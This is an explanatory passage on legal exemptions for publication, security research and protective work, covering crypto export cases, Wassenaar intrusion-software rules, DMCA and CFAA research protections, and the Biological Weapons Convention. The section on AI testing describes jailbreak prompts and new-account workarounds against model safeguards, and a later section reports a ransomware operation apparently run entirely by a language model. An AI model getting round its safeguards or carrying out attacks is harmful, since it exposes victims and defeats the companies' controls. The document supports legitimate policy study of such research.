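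- Karn argued that treating the book and the disk differently was irrational and so denied him due process. Richey disagreed, because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

The last point is correct but weak, because having to type or scan a few hundred lines might stop a casual user but would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service, which was among the government's main worries. Karn also argued that the code was already available abroad. Richey declined to weigh this argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy.

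The transfer to Commerce reopened the case, because the emergency-powers law behind the new controls did not expressly bar judicial review. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional questions. Commerce then also classified the disk as a controlled item. The case was still pending when the government exempted most public source code in January 2000, and Karn let the court dismiss it as moot. Karn (2000) wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that the outcome was less satisfying than winning but that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

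### Bernstein and Junger

Two other plaintiffs brought a broader challenge. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions for writing the program. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of these, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

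Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein showed how to build an encryption system around one. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

In May 1999 a panel of three appeals judges ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needed official permission before publishing, and American courts rarely accept that. The majority found three faults in it:

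- Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline.
- A disappointed applicant could not go to court.

The majority rejected the idea that any "direct functionality", however slight, could cancel the protection of speech. But it limited its holding to source code and expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge accepted that source code could be expressive but regarded exchanging it as conduct that people don't commonly associate with expression.

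Much of the ruling concerned procedure. The court might have upheld a system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge, even if it controlled the same code.

In September 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court, where Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in 2002, the government's lawyer said the government would not enforce several parts of them, and the judge then ended the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016) reports that the judge ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake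 a plaintiff needs in order to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a license, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained controlled code. The trial court upheld the rules, finding that source code was more functional than expressive.

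In April 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. *Junger v. Daley* held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly and materially reduce it. The record did not settle whether the government had met this standard, so the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider the case under the new rules.

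Karn overstated the law when he wrote in June 2000 that two appeals courts now protected source code, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion nine months earlier. *Junger* was still a significant precedent for programmers, but none of the three suits produced a final judgment striking down the export controls.

### Public source code on notice

The new rule of January 2000 gave programmers most of what they had asked for. The Bureau of Export Administration allowed anyone to export publicly available encryption source code without review if, by the time of export, they sent the bureau a copy or its internet address. They could do this by email, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes. People who later passed the code on did not have to notify anyone. If the code's owner charged royalties on products built with it, the code went through License Exception ENC instead,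 which also required only a notice.

Officials said they had written the allowance partly for open-source software. Nobody could knowingly send the code to any of the seven embargoed countries, but posting it on a public website did not count as doing so. The embargo therefore had almost no effect on posted code, though it still prohibited deliberately emailing a copy to someone in Iran, for example.

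In October 2000, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended the allowance to object code compiled from the same source, if the distributor distributed it for free. In 2011 the bureau removed such object code from the export rules entirely. Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software* (2011) quotes the bureau's reasoning that controlling this software would achieve nothing, because there were no restrictions on making it public and anyone could then download it.

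In March 2021 the government also ended the notice requirement for most public source code, the "vast majority" of it according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021). The exception is "non-standard cryptography", which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* by the law firm Wiley. Someone who posts that kind of code must still email the Bureau and the encryption request coordinator, and must tell them if its web address changes. Keeping the notice requirement for this code makes sense because officials and outside experts have had less chance to study unfamiliar methods than standard ones.

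### The Dutch influenza paper

A dispute in the Netherlands tested a differently worded exemption on much more dangerous research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a study of whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. In 2012 the Dutch government told him he needed an export license to send the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. Fouchier objected but applied. The government granted the license that April, and the paper was published in June.

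The license requirement came from the European Union's rules on dual-use exports, which cover know-how for producing certain dangerous viruses. The rules exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". They define basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. That exemption depends on the purpose of the research, whereas the American exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish.

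Erasmus challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the study was basic research and that its methods were already public. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons. It found that the study had a practical aim and the paper went beyond what was already public. Virologists protested that much of their work could fail the test for basic research, since people who study how a disease spreads usually hope to help control it.

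In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the 2013 ruling aside on procedural grounds. Erasmus had received its license, so it no longer had a sufficient legal interest in the dispute. The court did not decide whether the paper qualified as basic research.

The public-domain exemption could hardly have helped Fouchier, because a new result enters the public domain only when it is published. The U.S. Commerce Department's rules avoid this problem by exempting a manuscript as soon as its author submits it for open publication, so an American laboratory could have sent a comparable unclassified paper to a Dutch journal without a license. The United States restricts such work mainly through conditions on research funding.

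### Does publication help defenders more?

The case for exempting publication is strongest in cryptography. Other experts can attack a published method and find its flaws before people rely on it, and the Ninth Circuit's majority noted that cryptographers compile each other's code for this purpose. Publishing the code also helps people defend themselves directly, since anyone who downloads a good encryption program can immediately use it to protect their messages.

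Publishing a method of attack is risky. Once the Windows exploit EternalBlue was public, both security testers and criminals could use it, and hospitals that had not yet patched their computers were exposed. A paper on a dangerous virus may help scientists watch for warning signs in nature or prepare vaccines, but those benefits can take years. Whether publication helps defenders on balance depends largely on whether they can act on it before attackers do.

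Supporters of the exemption also argue that governments can't recall public knowledge, so controlling it is pointless. This is a good reason to stop controlling code that is already on the internet, but not to release something new. If anything, it favors more care before release, because a government can refuse a license to one buyer or withdraw it later, but can't withdraw a published paper or an open-weight AI model (one that anyone can download and run).

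In Karn's case, publication added little risk because the book was in shops and the code was already on foreign websites. That is much harder to argue for an important new result, since journals look for findings that nobody has published before. The argument that the material is already available is therefore weakest for the research that most needs a decision.

Timing makes that decision harder. Under NSDD-189, agencies must consider secrecy before they fund a project, which is fair to researchers but requires officials to foresee the results. The directive also requires periodic reviews of grants already awarded, which may catch some unexpected results. The Dutch government intervened after the study was finished, when it could judge the actual paper, but by then the scientists had good reason to expect that they could publish it.

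## Exemptions for good-faith security research

The exemption for published research is of limited use to people who find security flaws. They usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish only after the maker has a fix, so that criminals don't learn of the flaw first. Until then the research is unpublished, so export controls may apply if the maker is abroad. Copyright and hacking laws can also make it illegal to look for the flaw. Since 1998, American lawmakers and officials have created several exemptions for this work, most of which depend partly on the researcher's good faith.

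### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the export controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic and the software behind commercial spyware to their common lists. Just Security reported that the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, whose seller marketed it to secret police as a way to install spyware covertly.

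The drafters first defined "intrusion software". It had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

Many ordinary exploits fit the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of "intrusion software", so the drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled to let researchers keep exchanging exploits. They controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the know-how ("technology") for developing it.

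This distinction didn't work well in practice. Just Security doubted there was a real difference between a security auditor's hidden program and the code that installs it. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth, listed defensive tools that the text seemed to cover. One was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment where analysts run captured malware and communicate with it to see what it does. Another was software that automatically writes an exploit to prove a flaw is real. Cisco had released an exploit against the ransomware TeslaCrypt so that victims could extract the key and recover their files.

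The control on know-how caused problems for people reporting software flaws. Software makers give low priority to flaws that existing protections block, so the most valuable reports explain how an attacker can reliably get past those protections. Such an explanation is also know-how for developing intrusion software. Bratus argued that researchers need to exchange more than code samples, because they must understand how an attack works to defend against others like it.

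### The 2015 American proposal

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada, and almost no license exceptions would apply. Makers of penetration-testing tools, which simulate break-ins, would lose License Exception ENC, the encryption exception many relied on. Applicants might have to hand over source code. The Bureau stated that the controlled know-how included proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

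The Bureau planned to look favorably on sales to most US subsidiaries and to commercial partners in allied countries. But it would presume against any item that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, the ability to exploit a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. This was a strange presumption for security research, since a newly discovered flaw is a zero-day until someone reports it. The Bureau said in separate guidance that it would not control information about a flaw and its causes. Bratus replied that detailed knowledge of the cause makes an exploit possible.

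Researchers could not easily rely on the exemption for published work either. Bratus's group could study power grid equipment only by signing confidentiality agreements. He also supervised many foreign students and might have needed a license to discuss controlled research with them.

The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters complained that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) also found that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for research. That criticism carries some weight because Privacy International had itself campaigned to restrict spyware exports.

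The department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to get the intrusion-software controls removed entirely. The other members did not agree even to narrow the wording that year, but they accepted narrower wording in December 2017.

### The 2017 exemptions

The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes. The members narrowed the control on tools to "command and control" of intrusion software, which excluded some tools that merely communicate with it. They exempted software limited to providing basic updates. And they exempted know-how that people exchange for two purposes:

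- **Vulnerability disclosure** means identifying, reporting or analyzing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it.
- **Cyber incident response** means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

Both exemptions combine a purpose test with a recipient test. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped negotiate them, said in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy* that arms-control specialists dislike exempting items by intended use because "it's considered too easy to get around". The recipient test makes the disclosure exemption harder to abuse. A spyware company can call a sale to a secret police force "disclosure", but the sale does not qualify because the police are not responsible for fixing the flaw.

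Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that export paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry by days or weeks. This is plausible, since defenders in several countries had to share malicious code and analysis quickly. But she also wrote that every member except the United States had already adopted the 2013 controls, so some delays should have occurred in Europe by then. She mentioned researchers censoring themselves, but gave no example of a defender who had to wait for a license. The 2013 text was clearly too broad, but there is less evidence that it caused harm than that people feared it would.

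### How License Exception ACE works

The United States adopted the revised controls and License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in October 2021. They took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that the export controls do not cover exploits themselves or anything already published. The controls also do not cover port scanners or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. They do cover tools specially designed to launch and control exploits, the related know-how, and systems that tap a country's main internet links to search for individuals and map their contacts. If a testing tool has working encryption, the exporter generally uses License Exception ENC (for encryption items) instead of ACE (for cybersecurity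 items).

**Where is the recipient?** American export rules sort countries into groups. Group E contains the most heavily embargoed countries. Group D contains countries of concern, in five lists: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country can be on several lists.

**Is the recipient a government?** The answer decides most cases:

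| Recipient's country | Private recipients | Government recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Group E, such as Iran | None | None |
| D:1 or D:5, such as China | Banks, insurers, medical institutions and US subsidiaries can get hacking tools. Others qualify only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. | None, with narrow exceptions |
| Only D:2, D:3 or D:4, such as Israel | All | None, with narrow exceptions |
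| Elsewhere | All | All |

In 2021, the narrow exceptions applied to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. National incident-response teams there can receive controlled items to respond to an attack, disclose a flaw or investigate a crime. Police and courts can receive traces of a computer intrusion if the victim was a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or a US subsidiary.

In ACE, the eCFR's definition of "government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as telecoms companies, utilities, airlines and railways if a government controls at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. The encryption rules of 2000 did not count utilities as governments. ACE's wider definition is reasonable because a state-owned phone company is an obvious place from which to spy on people.

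**What does the exporter know?** Even if the first three answers are favorable, an exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, at the time of export that the use will be unauthorized. An exporter doesn't lose the exception because an apparently honest customer later commits a crime, but it can't ignore obvious warning signs.

When the Bureau revised the rule in May 2022, it placed a similar condition on License Exception ENC. Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* explains that exporters could otherwise have avoided ACE's limits by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

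DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) criticized ACE for depending so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. This criticism seems too harsh for sales to private companies in most of the world, where the exporter mainly has to check for warning signs. It is fairer for sales to China, where the exporter may have to establish who owns the customer and whether the customer is responsible for fixing a particular flaw.

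Running a penetration-testing program from a server in the United States does not count as exporting it, even if the target is abroad. Testers who travel can carry the software on a laptop to most countries under a license exception for tools of the trade.

### One flaw, two recipients

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in China. She has code that exploits the flaw, a write-up explaining how to develop the exploit, and an unpublished, unencrypted tool that delivers the exploit and controls the router afterwards.

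A researcher first sends her exploit code, write-up and tool to the manufacturer so that it can fix a flaw. The new controls don't cover the exploit code. The write-up is controlled know-how, but it is exempt as vulnerability disclosure. That exemption doesn't cover software, so the tool needs a separate one, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows the export because the manufacturer is private and responsible for the fix. She can send all three without applying for a license.

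She then considers sending the same package to a Chinese government agency:

| Item | Agency that has to fix its own routers | Intelligence service that wants to use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | No license under these controls | No license under these controls |
| Write-up | No license | License |
| Delivery tool | License | License |

The official guidance is confusing about whether the write-up needs a license. In its FAQs, the Bureau says that sending cybersecurity items to such governments requires a license even for vulnerability disclosure. But in the 2021 rule, it said that the exemption for know-how applies regardless of the type of recipient. The two statements are compatible only if the FAQ answer refers to items that are still controlled, such as the tool. A cautious researcher who read only the FAQs might well apply for a license she didn't need.

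The exploit code is the easiest of the three to send to the intelligence service, even though it is the part that breaks in, because the 2013 decision left exploits uncontrolled. The researcher would still have to check sanctions and blacklists, and the State Department may control an exploit as a weapon if it is for military attack.

If the intelligence service belonged to a friendly country outside Group D, ACE would not exclude it for being a government agency. But an intelligence service that asks for a working attack probably intends to use it on someone else's router, so the researcher would have reason to know of unauthorized use and would need a license for the write-up and the tool.

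### What happened to the spyware sellers

The exemptions for researchers gave spyware companies little direct help, because these companies sell to governments that want to exploit flaws rather than fix them. American rules also place a stricter, worldwide control on equipment and software for secretly intercepting communications, and that control takes precedence over ACE.

A license requirement is not a ban. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that Wassenaar members, unlike those of the former CoCom, can't formally review or veto one another's exports.

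The European Union put intrusion software on its control list in 2015. Hinck wrote in 2018 that continuing revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had pushed the EU to start rewriting its rules. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation still lists intrusion software as a controlled item. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but automatically adopts its lists. It tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then substantially loosened its licensing requirements a few months later.

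Tightening the researchers' exemption would probably not have stopped these sales. The bigger weakness was that officials who also had diplomatic and commercial interests to consider could approve them.

### Copyright and hacking law

Even a researcher who sends nothing abroad can violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress wrote the law with films and music in mind, but it also applies to copyrighted software, including the software in cars and medical devices.

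The act has permanent exemptions for security work, but they are narrow:

- **Encryption research.** The researcher must have obtained the work lawfully, must need to break the protection, and must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts also consider the researcher's training or employment, how the researcher shared the results, and whether the copyright owner heard about them.
- **Security testing.** The owner or operator of the computer must authorize the test. Courts consider whether the tester used the results only to improve security, or shared them with the developer.

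Congress also let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to interfere with lawful uses during the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

Since 2015 the temporary exemptions have included a broader one for good-faith security research. It covers devices the researcher acquired lawfully, as well as computers whose owner or operator agrees to the test. The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, work in an environment designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security. These conditions are more practical than a test of motives alone, because a researcher can choose a safe environment and document it beforehand.

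The copyright exemption does not protect researchers from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The department took most of its definition of such research from the copyright exemption and warned that looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

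The policy reduced the chance of prosecution without making any conduct legal. The department can change it without asking Congress, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. Prosecutors apply the definition only after the research, when they can examine what the researcher did with the results. That probably makes their decisions more accurate, but it leaves researchers less certain in advance whether their work will qualify.

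### The refusal for AI testing

In the 2024 round of exemptions, researchers asked for one for testing generative AI. The original petition concerned racial, gender and other biases, but supporters broadened it to "trustworthiness" research, including whether a model would produce harmful or infringing output. Groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that such purposes were "effectively without any limit at all". The Register was willing to consider the broad category because researchers used similar methods to investigate different kinds of harm.

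She also thought that the research would probably qualify as fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. But in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) she recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the researchers didn't seem to be breaking Section 1201 in the first place:

| Obstacle for researchers | How they get around it | The Register's view |
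|---|---|---|
| A company requires an account or bans a user | Open a new account or borrow a colleague's | Most trial courts have held that using valid login details does not circumvent a lock, even without permission. |
| The service limits how quickly users can send requests | Slow down, or change internet address | Slowing down is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it. |
| Safeguards block harmful output | Write "jailbreak" prompts, which trick the model into answering | The system appears to process these like any other prompt. |

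If researchers hacked into the login system itself, she noted, Section 1201 could apply.

The Register's other reason was that an exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. A paper the researchers themselves cited supported her on this point. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, acknowledged that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper also observed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, because researchers could run those on their own computers without risking suspension.

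Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that its refusal to grant the exemption was not a judgment on the underlying policy, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, had supported an exemption.

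The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argued that the Office's reasons for refusing an exemption were good news, because they clarified that common testing techniques don't violate Section 1201. This is mostly right, but an exemption would have been more reassuring, because the Register based her conclusions on what she called a thin record and a court could disagree with her. She also stressed that she was not approving of researchers who break a company's terms of service.

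### Proposals for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise would address suspensions, which a copyright exemption can't prevent. But a company has to distinguish testers from criminals, and both may send the same prompt asking for instructions to make malware. Some companies therefore check users in advance, through special access programs for defenders.

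In a letter supporting the copyright exemption, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, argued that legal uncertainty was likely to discourage research, citing the large number of people who had signed an open letter calling for protection. The signatures show that the concern was widespread, but not how many studies people abandoned. Researchers had continued to publish jailbreaks of commercial models, and the Register cited several of their papers.

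As of late 2026, AI testers still don't have their own exemption under Section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round of rulemaking (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). In October it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review after opponents objected. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The first comments on new or expanded exemptions are due on December 7, 2026, and any the Librarian grants would take effect in October 2027.

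### Judging good faith in advance

Officials can check some parts of good faith before the research starts, such as whether the owner has agreed to the test, whether the researcher will work on an isolated machine, and whether the recipient of a report is responsible for fixing the flaw. It is much harder to check what someone will do with the results.

The Bureau advises organizers of security training to decide whether a course qualifies as vulnerability disclosure or incident response by considering who the students are, why they are taking it, what it will give them, and what they will do with it afterwards. An organizer can usually tell who the students are and what they will learn from a guest list and a syllabus, but has to rely largely on the students' word for their reasons and plans. In one of the Bureau's examples, a security professional from a US company trains the staff of a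 partner company in a D:1 country, and a few of that country's officials plan to attend. The trainer needs a license because the officials will be there, whatever they intend to do with the lessons.

Qualifications used to be a rough guide to good faith, since few people outside the profession had the skill to use advanced hacking tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill required, so it is no longer clear who is using these tools. It cites JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. A tool's developer can require a human to approve each attack, but a criminal can approve them all. If anyone can run a capable tool, an applicant's ability to use one is weaker evidence of good faith, and the target's consent becomes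 more important.

A consent requirement works well for a penetration tester with a signed contract, but it excludes the researcher who tests a company's live service without permission. That researcher may be the only outsider willing to report what the company would prefer to hide. The Register faced this problem with a proposed AI exemption, which would have covered tests on other people's systems only if the operator agreed. She pointed out that researchers with the operator's agreement would not need an exemption.

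## The "protective purposes" allowance in weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so governments that work with deadly germs mostly judge for themselves whether that work is protective, whereas a prosecutor can examine a security researcher's claim to have acted in good faith. The Soviet Union used the treaty's allowance for protective work to hide an enormous weapons program. The United States later built a model of a germ bomb and maintained that the project was defensive, which is a harder case to judge.

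### Two bans and one allowance

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has two parts. The first bans germs and toxins (poisons such as those that living things produce) unless a country can justify the types and quantities by "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". On a plain reading, this lets a government keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. The second part bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to spread germs or toxins in war or for other hostile ends. It has no allowance for protective work, so on the same reading a government may not keep a germ bomb, even to test a gas mask.

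Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note to the treaty on the United Nations' website, interprets the two named purposes as covering medical work, such as vaccines and antidotes, and equipment, such as protective clothing and filters. The treaty doesn't define "peaceful", and Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that it doesn't mention research either. Members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the banned items, so a government can argue that merely studying them falls outside the ban, whatever the purpose.

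If the drafters had listed forbidden germs instead, they would have needed exceptions for medical laboratories, which use many of the same germs, and those exceptions would probably have depended on purpose again. Lists also go out of date. According to Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, the purpose wording was meant to keep new technology from making the treaty obsolete. Article I covers genetically engineered germs without any amendment, even though scientists developed genetic engineering only after diplomats had settled the text in 1971. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, expect it to cover germs designed with AI too.

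The drawback is that somebody has to judge the purpose. Britain's 1969 draft already had the purpose wording, and NTI notes that it also proposed a procedure for making and investigating complaints. Hansard (1971) records that by November 1971 the British MP Greville Janner was asking the government to restore automatic fact-finding by the UN Secretary-General. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections. Cross and Klotz report in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

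Under the final text, each government enforces the ban on its own territory. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations and then complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and three other countries have a veto. This procedure also does little for countries that are falsely accused. In 2022 Russia falsely alleged that Ukraine was hosting US-backed weapons research. Other governments rejected the charge, but Ukraine had no neutral inspector to clear its name. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that such allegations don't lead to independent fact-finding.

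### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Soviet leaders decided to build a new generation of biological weapons using genetic engineering at about the time their diplomats were negotiating the text. The program included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical organization. Civilian cover suited a test based on purpose because a vaccine factory can legitimately own much of what a weapons factory needs.

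Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet program in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak struck Sverdlovsk, near a secret weapons facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the program, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in May 1990, outside the treaty's procedures. Cross and Klotz suggest that the two countries wanted to avoid sharing sensitive intelligence with so many governments. The pressure led to an agreement on mutual visits to facilities, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to saying that the program had been strictly defensive.

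The loose wording of Article I did not cause any of this, since no reasonable reading allows a government to develop germs for military use. When Russia proposed in 1995 to define more than a dozen of the treaty's terms, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it didn't know what the words meant. The Soviet government used the allowance as a cover story and relied on secrecy to keep anyone from checking it.

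Secrecy may also have encouraged the Soviet program in another way. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a US deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied the Americans had a hidden program. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never really stopped, and neither side could send inspectors to check.

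### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret American projects in the New York Times:

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a contractor build and test a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. The agency had first tried and failed to obtain a real one. Intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts.
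- In Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory from goods on the open market, to see how easily terrorists could do the same.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The teams on the first two projects used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that day that the third team had not yet made its strain. She said the Pentagon had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one.

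The government argued that the treaty allows defensive work and that all three projects were defensive. CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision on this basis, and several departments agreed in a review led by a White House lawyer. After the tests, a State Department official objected that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

Enemark supports the objection by pointing to the wording of the treaty's second ban, which concerns what a device was "designed" for, not what its owner intends. Someone may intend to stir paint with a rifle, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, Clear Vision was probably a breach. Bacchus was questionable because the equipment could have made real germs, and Jefferson was probably lawful because it used a small amount of a known threat to test a defense.

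The CIA's defenders can reply that a bomblet without a fuse arguably isn't a weapon, and that someone who designs a model for a wind tunnel hasn't designed it for hostile use. Enemark cites Leonard, who negotiated the text, as explaining that the treaty was never meant to permit delivery devices for defensive purposes. But when the Times reporters described the secret research to Leonard in 2001, he called it "foolish, but not illegal", and said that work on munitions could be justified in some circumstances.

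The stricter reading of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a defensive motive does not excuse building a weapon, still seems better. Article I includes an allowance for protective work in its ban on agents and toxins but not in its ban on weapons and delivery equipment. If a defensive motive excused building a bomb, a country could build every part of a biological weapon and claim that it was studying the threat.

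Jefferson shows the weakness of a purpose test more clearly, because even critics who accept the project must trust the government's account of its aims. The Acronym Institute reported that Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior official in Russia's Munitions Agency, said vaccines were allowed but a new strain of anthrax would be a violation. Yet Russian scientists had said they made the original strain for peaceful research. When a reporter asked Clarke whether the United States considered the Russian work lawful, she said only that the government was concerned about anyone spreading such technology. American officials conceded to the Times that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects.

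### Who reviewed the American projects

With no outside inspectors, the United States relied on its own lawyers and guidelines. A 1969 memorandum by Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, permitted research into "offensive aspects" of germs where necessary to develop defenses. In 1975 Kissinger's successor, Brent Scowcroft, listed what the treaty allowed, including protective clothing, detectors and "vulnerability studies". Tucker argues that the secret projects clearly went beyond that list, which did not mention new germs or ways of turning them into weapons. However, "vulnerability studies" is a vague term that a lawyer could probably interpret broadly.

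Clarke told reporters that the work had gone through thorough legal review and that Congress had been briefed on it. But former officials told the Times that the Pentagon hadn't reported the germ factory to the White House and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs.

After the September 11 attacks and the deadly anthrax letters that followed, the U.S. government expanded this kind of research. Civilian biodefense spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Gerald Parker, a Homeland Security official, said that the department's new biodefense center would not make germs more harmful just to see what would happen. He said it might do so if there was validated information that somebody else already had and that American defenses might fail. This condition is better than a claim of defensive purpose alone because it requires evidence of a particular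 threat, but other countries can't check that evidence if it is secret.

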